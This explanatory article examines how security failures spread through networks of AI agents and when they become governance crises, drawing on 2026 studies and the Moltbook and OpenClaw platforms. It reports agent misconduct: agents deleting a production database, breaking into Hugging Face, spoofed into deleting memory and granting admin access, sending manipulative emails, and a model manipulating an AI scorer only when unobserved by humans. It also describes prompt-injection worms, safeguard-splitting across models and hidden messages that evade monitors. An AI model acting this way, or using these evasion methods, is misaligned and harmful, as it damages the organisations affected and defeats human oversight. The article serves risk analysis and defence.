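# Security failures in large networks of AI agents and the governance crises they can cause

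## What agent networks are and when a security failure becomes a governance crisis

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as web browsers, code and online accounts. An agent network is a set of AI agents that exchange messages, software or services, whether or not one organisation runs them all. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and negotiate purchases, and agents from different companies are beginning to deal with each other. A break-in or an error in one part of a network can then cause damage in several others, and the people who have to repair it may have no authority over most of the machines involved.

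### From one agent to a network

Most of these agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and begins again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and the results back into text. The study's definition of an agent excludes systems without this loop. The study uses words like "plans" to describe patterns of output, and does not claim that there is humanlike understanding or intent behind them.

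Programs acted on their own online long before LLMs. According to *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, AI agents differ from those earlier programs in how much their designers decide beforehand. A trading bot had a fixed objective and a short list of permitted actions, so an observer could write down most of what it might do, and most of the ways it might fail, before it ran. An agent picks its tools and intermediate steps as it runs, so nobody can write a full list in advance. This is already a problem for companies. Reid and colleagues report that many agent projects never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise.

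Suppose a company uses an agent to buy server hardware. The company is the agent's operator, meaning it runs the agent and sets its task and permissions. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, usually a different firm. The operator gives the agent tools (web search, email, the ordering system) and credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let it use those systems. The operator also sets a spending limit, say $20,000, and may add a memory, which is a store of notes that carries over between sessions.

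The supplier also has an agent, which quotes prices and books deliveries. Once the buyer's agent writes to the supplier's agent, the two form a very small network. Agents can be linked even if they never write to each other, because Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and change. Links therefore appear without anyone planning them. For example, a supplier may replace a sales clerk with an agent and tell nobody, or a customer may send an agent to a help desk built for people.

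Deals between two agents were still unusual in mid-2026. Agents from the vendor Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but humans negotiate for the suppliers. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Much of the concern about agent networks is about how they may develop, and there is less evidence about large open networks than about small closed ones.

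### Three tiers of common control

The Australian study, published on 10 August 2026, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two of their agents share. The accompanying plain-language summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), gives the reason: what anyone can do about a given risk depends on how much governance the agents share, regardless of their design, task or number.

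Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect, pause or rewrite any part of the system. An example is a help desk where one agent sorts employees' requests and passes them to others that reset passwords or grant access.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. The server purchase falls into this tier if the buyer and the supplier meet in a marketplace with binding terms. Reid and colleagues compare the tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, with no single body in charge of the whole flight. Such flights are still routine because both countries follow a framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization, and everyone involved knows who is responsible for what.

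In *open environments* there is no such framework. The purchasing agent searches the web, finds a seller it has never dealt with, and starts negotiating. Its operator cannot tell whether the other side is an agent or who runs it. The operator can confine the agent to narrow, harmless tasks, or it can adopt voluntary standards and rely on shared registries where agents look each other up. Reid and colleagues call this second arrangement polycentric governance, and they concede that its infrastructure is largely immature.

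Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but their examples suggest that operators also change tier by accident. A company with a customer-service agent may believe that it runs a closed system until a customer's agent contacts it. Part of the system then belongs to someone else.

Four governance practices come under most strain, according to the study. Attribution means establishing which agent, operator and developer stand behind an action. Authorisation means making sure that each agent acts within a mandate from someone entitled to give it. Oversight means that the people responsible can see what agents do, understand it and step in. Evaluation means establishing, before deployment and during it, that the system is fit for its purpose. All four weaken as common control falls away, each in its own manner:

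| Practice | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The record of one decision lies scattered across several agents, but the organisation can piece it together | Each organisation's logs stop at its own boundary | No body issues identities, so an agent can come back under a new name |
| Authorisation | An agent without a permission gets another agent to act for it | A deal binds both sides before anyone can correct it | Nobody can force a shutdown if an agent copies itself and keeps running |
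| Oversight | Agents act faster than people can review | No participant sees the pattern across all the agents | Messages between agents can drift into formats that people cannot read |
| Evaluation | Agents that pass their tests singly can fail together | No participant can test the whole system | Unknown agents may hide what they can do, and old tests go stale |

The server purchase shows how an agent's authorisation can go out of date at the federated tier. In this hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, the negotiation lasts for days. Partway through, a manager notices that the $20,000 limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the supplier has a commitment and may already be shipping, and the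 buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agent signed would have prevented the over-limit purchase.

The open tier weakens attribution the most. An operator can still authorise and monitor its own agents, but it cannot, by itself, find out who operates an unfamiliar agent. It needs an agent identifier, a verifiable record that ties an agent to its operator and permissions. The identifier is useful only if others trust its issuer. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for such records are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. The nearest precedent they offer is Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that secure connections to websites, but nobody has the funding or standing to build an equivalent for agents.

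Sources disagree about how new these failures are. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources holds that none is entirely new, but that agents make them faster, larger and harder to catch in time. Reid and colleagues consider some of them new, because many copies of one agent can share an identical flaw, unlike a workforce of separate people, and because an employer cannot deter a short-lived program by threatening to dismiss it. Both positions imply that an organisation can reuse some of its old rules for staff and suppliers but will have to replace others.

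### Whether agents on the open internet form a society

Some researchers call large populations of agents "societies", a word that suggests some kind of order among them. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, a paper from the South Korean university KAIST, deny the word to agents that merely meet on the open internet. They require four properties:

- **Individual objectives.** Each agent must pursue a goal of its own, even where it conflicts with the goals of others. The planner, executor and reviewer in a coding system fail, because all three exist to serve one job.
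- **Rules and governance.** Shared constraints must settle what agents may do, what they can see, how disputes end and what a violation costs.
- **Autonomy.** The agents themselves must make the decisions. Trading algorithms that carry out a fixed strategy fail, and an exchange full of them is at most a society of the firms that operate them.
- **Scale and complexity.** The population must be large and its interactions must last. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. A chatbot with billions of users also fails, since its copies form no ties with one another.

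Independent agents on the open internet do not meet the requirement for shared rules. They may post, gather information and make deals, but no common protocol, norm or procedure for disputes binds them. The open tier in the Australian study is much like this, at least where voluntary standards have not taken hold.

Other researchers apply a looser standard. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes an early analysis of more than 150,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That analysis introduced the term "silicon sociology" and concluded that persistent populations of agents develop reproducible social structures. Later papers on the same platform report weaker social structure. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) uses the word "society" but finds little to justify it, since no agent held influence for long and neither a stable structure nor a consensus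 formed. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes the contact between agents as transactional, with few mutual ties.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It argues that agents in two security incidents of 2026 did behave like human groups under threat, converging on the same place, forming new groups and opening back channels, whereas agents on Moltbook faced no threat and were only passing time. If that is right, agents show group behaviour under pressure, and their behaviour on a quiet platform is a poor guide to what they will do in an emergency. However, two incidents are limited evidence, and the argument relies heavily on an analogy with people.

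Much of the dispute is about definitions. Lee and colleagues examine what institutions a population has, while the Moltbook studies examine the patterns it shows. Patterns can arise without a rule-maker. Lee and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which LLM agents settled on shared conventions through decentralised interaction, but they discount it because the agents were nearly identical and had only two conventions to choose from. The question about institutions matters more to someone who has to deal with a failure, because a population of agents may have conventions, cliques and back channels without having anyone who can order a halt.

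### Three kinds of trouble

Security failures in agent networks differ in who, if anyone, is behind them. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed two categories of AI incident, one for attacks on AI systems and one for harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. Separating misuse from malfunction is useful because only misuse has a culprit, and it gives three kinds of incident: attacks, misuse and malfunction.

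In an attack on an agent, an outsider hijacks or misleads it. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text that the agent will read and treat as an instruction. Lee and colleagues give the example of a product description with a hidden instruction to buy the product. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers at Zenity Labs injected text that made an agent open a new chat connection, through which it then took messages from a bot under the attacker's control.

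Some attacks are *made with agents*. For example, a fraudulent supplier might register dozens of agents that vouch for one another, so that a purchasing agent checking the supplier's reputation finds what look like many satisfied customers. Security researchers call one party's use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

*An agent can exceed its task without an attacker.* Reid and colleagues mention that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. In the gravest case of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. US guidance from October 2026 calls an agent's action a "control incident" if it is significant, neither an operator nor an attacker instructed it, and it compromises the limits on the agent's task or the means of human oversight.

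Any of these can also end as a near miss, an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

The kinds overlap in practice. If an attacker hijacks a company's purchasing agent, the agent is a victim at that company and a weapon at its supplier. The supplier can't tell the three kinds apart at first, because it sees only an unfamiliar agent doing something it should not. Yet each kind needs a different response: a hijacked agent needs new credentials and a closed entry point, a hostile one needs to be blocked and perhaps reported to the police, and one that overstepped on its own raises questions for its operator and the developer of its model. Attribution therefore comes early in any response, but open networks weaken it more than any other practice.

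### A test for a governance crisis

Most failures of all three kinds stay small. A failure is *systemic* when it spreads through the links between agents or affects many of them at once because they share a weakness. Shared weaknesses are common. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Companies with no connection to each other may therefore run agents with the same weakness.

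A systemic failure becomes a *governance crisis* when four conditions hold together:

1. The harm crosses from one organisation to others.
2. No party sees the whole failure.
3. No party can stop the whole failure.
4. No rule says who must act.

The test is this reference's own and has no legal standing, though its last three conditions draw on gaps that Reid and colleagues identify. A failure must meet all four conditions because each is fairly ordinary by itself. Harm crosses organisations whenever a supplier ships faulty parts, and a contract deals with it. Air traffic has no single controller, but a treaty organisation coordinates the controllers it has. A failure that doesn't meet the fourth condition may still be a terrible emergency, but someone is responsible for handling it.

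An incident in the AI Village meets none of the test's four conditions. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents running on models from several developers share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, was asked to look the list up and created an empty file whose name implied 93 entries. Every agent that came across the file then took it as proof that the list had existed. The four searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. A human eventually ended the search. The false belief spread from agent to agent, but the harm was limited to one project. Its staff could read the chat and the files, had the power to stop the agents, and were plainly responsible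 for doing so. They later banned o3.

The case that passes is a hypothetical one that Reid and colleagues describe. Many agents rely on a popular volunteer-run server that hosts tools such as a market data feed or a translation service. An attacker makes a routine-looking update to one tool. The tool still returns the data that agents expect, but its responses also include an instruction to forward a copy of whatever the agent is working on to an outside address. Some agents comply. Others summarise the response for an agent at a partner organisation and include the instruction in the summary. Within hours, agents are following the instruction at dozens of organisations that have no business with one another.

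The harm has crossed organisations. The server's operator does not know which agents connect to it, and each victim has only its own logs, so nobody can see the whole attack. The operator can withdraw the tool, but it cannot remove copies of the instruction that have already spread. Each victim may well have a legal duty to act on its own systems, but those duties put nobody in charge of the rest. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the operators of such shared services together to plan a joint halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one. The fourth condition is the easiest to change. If binding rules required the server's operator to coordinate the response and protected it legally when it did, the same attack would no longer meet all four conditions, even if it did as much damage.

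## Tracing how one failure spreads through a network of agents

The poisoned tool in the hypothetical case reached some agents directly and others through the summaries that agents passed on. A failure can also hit agents that have no contact with each other if they run the same model and share its flaws. Feedback can also cause a failure, when agents magnify a small disturbance by reacting to each other, even though each one works as its operator intended. Responders have to find out which of these is happening, because isolating compromised agents helps contain a spreading message but doesn't stop feedback.

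### Instructions that pass from one agent to the next

An instruction spreads in three steps. An agent reads it, perhaps in an email, a web page or a message from another agent. The agent then treats it as a request to carry out. Finally, the agent puts the instruction into something that other agents will read, and the process starts again with each of them. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, and an agent worm does the same through agents.

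The second step is hard to prevent. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable mark to separate them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls prompt injection a structural feature of such systems, which developers can't fix like an ordinary bug. Rigid message formats would give attackers fewer opportunities, but they would also make agents somewhat less useful. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) points out, agents need free-form language to handle tasks that nobody planned for.

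The first studies of self-replicating prompts date from 2024. In the Morris II study, researchers planted a prompt in an email, and each AI email assistant that processed the email leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next. Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection study showed that plain text could copy itself among the agents of a single system. Gu and colleagues used an image instead. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), this one image could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps grew only logarithmically with the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at every step, reaching a million takes about 20 steps.

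### A threshold for spread

Whether an instruction dies out or takes off depends mostly on one number, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number:

R = contacts × chance of acceptance and passing on

The contacts are the agents that read something from a compromised agent while it is compromised. The chance is the probability that a given contact both follows the instruction and passes it on. R is then the average number of agents that each compromised agent compromises.

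Suppose each agent has 20 contacts and a 3% chance of passing the instruction to each one. Then R = 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. The first compromised agent, the seed, passes the instruction to 0.6 others on average, those pass it to 0.36 more, then 0.216, and so on. The spread dies out without intervention after reaching an average of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, counting the seed.

At 6%, R is 1.2. Each round now tends to be larger than the last, until the instruction starts to run out of fresh agents. Let z be the share of the network that a large outbreak eventually reaches. Over the whole outbreak, an average agent then faces R × z contacts that would each be enough to compromise it. If those contacts fall at random, the chance of facing none at all is e^(−Rz). The agents that face none are the ones that escape, and their share is 1 − z, so

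z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

For R = 1.2, the solution is about 0.31, so a large outbreak in a network of 1,000 agents would reach roughly 310 of them. In this simple model, a single seed sets off a large outbreak only about 31% of the time, because early chains often break by chance.

Doubling the chance of acceptance turns an outbreak of 2.5 agents into one that could take nearly a third of the network. The threshold also lets defenders prevent large outbreaks without making their agents immune. With acceptance still at 6%, cutting contacts from 20 to 16 is enough, because it lowers R to 0.96. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of LLM trading systems, describes a similar threshold that Kephart and White found for ordinary computer viruses. An infection persists only above that threshold, which depends on how often machines make contact and how quickly people clean them.

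The model assumes a large network of similar agents that mix at random, where every contact has the same independent chance of passing on the instruction. It also assumes that a compromised agent stops spreading the instruction after its 20 contacts and can't be compromised by it again. Real agent networks probably violate all of these assumptions.

For one thing, some agents have many more contacts than others. If 99 of every hundred agents have 10 contacts and the other has 1,000, perhaps because it runs a popular help desk, the average is still only about 20. With a 3% chance of compromising each contact, the formula gives R = 0.6 and predicts a small outbreak. But if the instruction reaches the busy agent, it will compromise 30 others on average.

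Acceptance rates also vary between agents, and agents with similar rates tend to cluster. Suppose half the agents run a model that accepts the instruction 6% of the time and the other half run one that never does. If they mix freely, R is 0.6, because half of every agent's contacts are immune. If agents deal mostly with others on the same model, as they might inside a company that buys everything from one vendor, R in the vulnerable half is close to 1.2. The average acceptance rate across the network is 3% in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference.

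Text can change as agents pass it on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well factual questions about the original could be answered from the new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An instruction should also become less effective as agents keep paraphrasing it, unless its author has prepared for that. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of worms that spread through stored files, includes a method for generating instructions that survive being summarised.

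Agents can also be reinfected by the same instruction. An operator may clean an agent but leave the instruction in a file that the agent reads every morning. The outbreak then continues at a low level when the model predicts that it will die out. R also doesn't measure how quickly an outbreak spreads. A person's assistant might take a month to make 20 contacts, while a busy trading agent might take a minute.

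### What the agent worms of 2026 achieved

The most direct evidence on the chance of acceptance in practice comes from *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run agents on their own machines and connect them to chat services. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Their worm starts from a single message. It gets into the settings that the agent loads at every restart, carries out its task from there, and spreads to other agents that the victim meets.

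Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, with five language models, three ways of delivering the worm and three kinds of harmful task. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. The worm travelled up to five hops from agent to agent, though it weakened along the way, mainly because the models garbled the text as they passed it on. The five models differed widely in how well they resisted it. An adapted version infected a second, independently written agent program at similar rates, so the weakness isn't limited to one program.

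With two contacts per agent, a 63% chance of acceptance would push R to 1.26, but the chance in ordinary use is almost certainly different. The trials measured what happens when a carefully designed attack reaches an agent running on default settings, not how often that would happen among strangers' agents. OpenClaw already has an option that confines an agent to a sandbox, an enclosed environment with no access to the rest of the machine, and it stopped the worm completely. But Zhang and colleagues examined public configurations and found that none of the deployments they observed had switched on the controls that would stop the worm from spreading.

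Another kind of worm uses an AI agent to break into computers, whether or not those computers run agents. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so people can stop it by patching the flaws those methods exploit. The new worm examines each machine, devises an attack to suit it, and tries another if that fails. It uses a freely downloadable model small enough for a single graphics processor, and runs the model on its victims' hardware.

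Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines in which they had planted common weaknesses. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. It went through as many as seven generations of copies. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, and exploited them. The most troubling feature for governance may be that no AI company could switch the worm off, because it has no customer account for a developer to suspend.

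Not all results suggest that failures spread easily. Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, persistent memory and a chat server, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks in early 2026. One researcher tried to start a worm by asking an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the text, recognised an attempt to extract data and refused. The researcher then tried hiding the instructions in an image and disguising them as official commands, but failed each time.

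### Shared software and credentials

Shared software can spread a failure between agents that never exchange a message, as the poisoned tool did. Many operators install the same add-on or code library and let it use some of their agents' permissions. If the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, adds something harmful to an update, all those agents receive it at about the same time.

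The reproduction number matters less here than the number of users. An add-on with 5,000 users can reach 5,000 agents directly. Even if only 3% of those agents followed a harmful instruction, 150 would be compromised before any of them passed it on.

Add-ons were also the most effective way to deliver the worm in Zhang and colleagues' trials. Attacks through them succeeded 82% of the time and got past the safety reasoning of all five models. Some models that blocked suspicious behaviour in other trials apparently treated the setup steps for a new add-on as routine. Anyone can publish an add-on in OpenClaw's marketplace after an automatic malware scan, with no mandatory code review, and malicious add-ons have already appeared there.

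Stolen credentials can spread the failure to systems that never ran the malicious software. Suppose that the purchasing agent in the server example holds a token for the supplier's ordering system, and a malicious add-on copies it. The attacker can now place orders from anywhere, and to the supplier's system these orders look like an ordinary customer's. Deleting the add-on does not cancel the token, so the buyer may believe it has dealt with the problem while the attacker is still using the supplier's system.

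Credentials are only useful if agents check them. One of the researchers testing the six agents changed his display name on the chat server to the name of an agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent noticed that his user ID didn't match the owner's and refused to obey. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted him as its owner. It deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative access.

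Shared documents can spread failures much as shared software does. Another researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, so he could change Ash's instructions whenever he liked without talking to it again. He added "holidays" with special rules. On one, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it sent another agent a manipulative email. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

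Ash then sent the link to a third agent, Jarvis, although nobody had told it to. Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis went on to obey the rules, so the documented spread is a single hop from Ash to Jarvis. Compared with the refused system update, this case suggests that acceptance depends a great deal on presentation. An agent that refuses an obvious attack may still pass along a document that seems friendly, and an attacker can keep trying different presentations.

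### One flaw in a thousand agents

Agents that run the same model may fail together without any contact, because the same input can defeat them all. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing under a certain kind of attack, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 agents. That figure is the same whether the agents fail independently or all share one flaw that the attack has a 1% chance of exploiting.

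What differs is how the loss is distributed. With independent failures, about 10 agents fail each time, and more than 20 would fail less than once in 500 attacks. The chance of losing all 1,000 is 0.01 multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is zero for any practical purpose. With a common flaw, nothing at all happens 99% of the time, and all 1,000 agents fail the other 1%. Spreading the agents over several models gives something in between:

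| Arrangement | Chance that any agents fail | Usual loss when they do | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents that fail independently | Over 99.99% | About 10 | 10 |
| Five models with separate flaws, 200 agents each | About 4.9% | 200 | 10 |
| One model with one common flaw | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

An operator with a single agent faces a 1% risk in each of these arrangements, so it can't tell them apart without knowing which models everyone else is using. Testing doesn't help much either, because a thousand tests on copies of the same agent may all find the same weakness or all miss it.

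Buying models from several developers is a less effective remedy than the middle row implies, because that row assumes the five models have unrelated flaws. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that different models often make identical mistakes. Hammond and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Few companies can afford to build leading models, so many agents depend on the same few models, and developers train those models on overlapping data.

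The bottom row is also too pessimistic, as two agents in Shapira and colleagues' study illustrate. Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. When a researcher sent each of them the same suspicious request to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, apparently because their memories and previous conversations differed. The two agents later compared notes in a shared channel and agreed on Doug's more cautious policy, so links between agents can carry warnings as well as attacks.

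In another test, the same pair got the right answer for a bad reason. A researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the chat account that the email said was stolen, and each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation. If the account really had been stolen, both would have gone on obeying the thief. The same problem can arise whenever one agent is used to check another, particularly if both run on the same model.

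### Feedback among agents that work as designed

A feedback loop can start without an attacker or a faulty agent. Suppose many buyers' agents stock up when prices rise, because they expect further rises, and suppliers' agents raise prices when orders increase. Each policy is reasonable by itself. If the buyers' agents order 3% more for each 1% rise in price, and the suppliers' agents add 0.2% to the price for each 1% of extra orders, a 1% rise causes a further rise of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on until the price settles about 2.5% higher. If the suppliers' agents add 0.4% instead, each rise is 1.2 times the last, and by the tenth round prices are climbing by about 6% a round.

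The numbers and arithmetic are the same as in the worm example. The disturbance dies out below one and grows above one, but it needs a different remedy. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* points out that defences which find and isolate compromised agents are useless against feedback through a shared environment, because no agent is compromised. The agents affect one another through an ordinary market price. In StockAgent, one of the trading systems the study examines, that is the price of the last matched trade, so any trade changes what all the other agents read. The study suggests circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far.

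Speed makes such loops more dangerous. Hammond and colleagues note that competition pushes firms to use trading agents that act much faster than their human supervisors. They propose enforced pauses, like the one that interrupted trading during the 2010 Flash Crash, and perhaps limits on how many agents may interact or how often they may update.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes two scenarios outside finance. In the first, agents trade energy on an electricity grid, and the risks include herding that makes the market volatile, collusion without explicit agreement, chaotic price movements, and communication among agents that nobody designed. In the second, interacting agents in social welfare end up scoring citizens although nobody set up a scoring system. Both are thought experiments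 built on published research, so they are useful for deciding what to monitor but not for estimating how likely a blackout is.

Shapira and colleagues tried four times to draw their agents into a loop. In the last attempt, a researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. In an earlier attempt, a researcher asked an agent to keep updating and checking a file, which left two background scripts running with no end point. The other two attempts ended quickly. In one, an agent was asked to watch its files until nothing changed, and it gave up after about three minutes. In the other, an agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin, and the exchange ended after six.

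Before these tests, an owner noticed two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one of them down. It turned out to be a false alarm, because a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. A runaway loop can look much like an ordinary conversation to an observer.

### Risk factors that cut across the routes

Hammond and colleagues sort the dangers of multi-agent systems by seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Three of these are most relevant to how security failures spread.

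Network effects include errors that agents pass on, flaws common to agents that use the same model, and rewiring, meaning changes in which agents deal with each other. If agents come to prefer others that answer faster or cost less, some will acquire far more connections than anyone intended. A developer's update can connect or disconnect many agents at once. The number of contacts in the spread formula can therefore change during an outbreak.

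Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops, cycles, chaos and phase transitions. In a phase transition, a small change abruptly alters how the whole system behaves. The move from R = 0.6 to R = 1.2 is a mild example. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on these dynamics has used small, abstract games with simple AI systems, and that as far as they know nobody has seen chaotic dynamics in the most advanced ones.

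Multi-agent security covers threats that arise because there are many agents. Some are familiar attacks on a larger scale, such as swarms that overwhelm a service or manipulate a rating system. Others combine agents with different abilities. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), an attacker split a harmful programming task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they produced it 43% of the time. The models and percentages are now outdated, but the method depends only on dividing the work so that no single request looks harmful.

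Some threats target a network's defenders. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents that described how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would do the scoring, but never when told that a human would. The experiment was small and somewhat artificial, since the researchers had supplied the idea, but it still counts against relying on one agent to supervise others. Agents may also be able to hide messages in innocent-looking text, which a monitor could miss even if it read every word.

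Schroeder de Witt has built a research field, multi-agent security, around such threats. He defines it as the study of threats that arise or grow through interaction between agents, the defences against them, and the trade-offs those defences impose. His main argument is that securing each agent individually is not enough, since agents can collude or attack together while each one's behaviour looks harmless. He also co-wrote Hammond and colleagues' report, so the two works are not independent evidence.

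One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, commented that multi-agent systems are "more a catalyst of other risks" than a particular risk in themselves. The distinction hardly matters to someone responding to an incident. Stolen passwords are an old problem, but when an agent passes one to forty other agents, a single company can't clean up the damage.

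### How far the laboratory evidence reaches

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations, which is a fair reason for scepticism. The agent worms ran on isolated test networks. Guan and colleagues planted the weaknesses that their worm exploited, and Zhang and colleagues designed their attack around one program's default settings. Shapira and colleagues' agents used real email and chat services, but people initiated most of their actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents also tended to ask for instructions even when told to act by themselves, and an agent that waits for its owner is poor at spreading a worm.

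The objection is strongest against the percentages. Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and not to estimate how often they do. The same caution applies to the 63% in the worm trials and the 62% of machines in Guan and colleagues' network, neither of which should be extrapolated to all the agents on the internet.

But artificial conditions can also make an attack look weaker than it would be in practice. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no means of hiding and left out improvements that would only have helped it avoid detection. Real attackers would not hold back in this way, and they could keep changing their approach until something worked. Defenders would also improve, helped by having read the studies.

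A few pieces of evidence come from outside the laboratory. The survey of OpenClaw configurations covered real deployments and found the same gap that the worm had exploited in the tests. The AI Village's imaginary contact list was also unstaged, though it was a small and harmless case.

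## Judging an open agent network: Moltbook and OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source program that the AgentWorm researchers attacked, runs a personal agent on the user's computer. Moltbook is an internet forum where such agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and within days it was famous for posts in which agents seemed to found religions and plot against humanity. Anyone can read the posts, so researchers could study an open agent network as it grew, and security specialists could see how badly it was protected.

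### How an agent joins

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. Users give the agent tasks through a chat service such as Telegram or Signal. It relies on an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude, and is most useful with access to its owner's email, calendar and accounts. Its add-ons, called skills, are folders of written instructions for particular tasks. By default, a scheduler called the heartbeat runs the agent through a checklist every 30 minutes.

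Moltbook comes as one of these add-ons. *Form Without Function* explains that the add-on instructs the agent to put an item on its checklist, which is to download a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. The agent then fetches a fresh copy every half hour and carries out the steps, which may include reading the feed, commenting and posting.

Registering an agent on Moltbook takes a single request to the server. According to *Form Without Function*, a person then confirms the agent by email and with a post on X, but *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. Moltbook's own figures fit the second account better. In June 2026, the site claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which people had verified only 206,839 (7%).

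Agents can also join platforms their owners never chose. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms such as Moltbook. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on a dating site for agents and was screening matches.

### Who could set or enforce rules

An agent's operator has the most control over it, through files that set its personality, memory and schedule. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers wrote a seven-step checklist and ran their own agents with it on Moltbook for a week. OpenClaw's maintainers choose the default settings, and the developer of the underlying model influences which requests the agent refuses. Moltbook controls its server and the files that agents download from it.

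Those files turned out to be a powerful lever. *Form Without Function* draws on 1.3 million posts from 40 days, up to 9 March 2026, and on 41 archived copies of the files. The researchers identified six changes and compared activity before and after each one, usually over seven days on each side:

| Date | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
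| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on new agents for their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell there from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A puzzle to verify posts, and looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
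| About 1 March | Complete redesign of the checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

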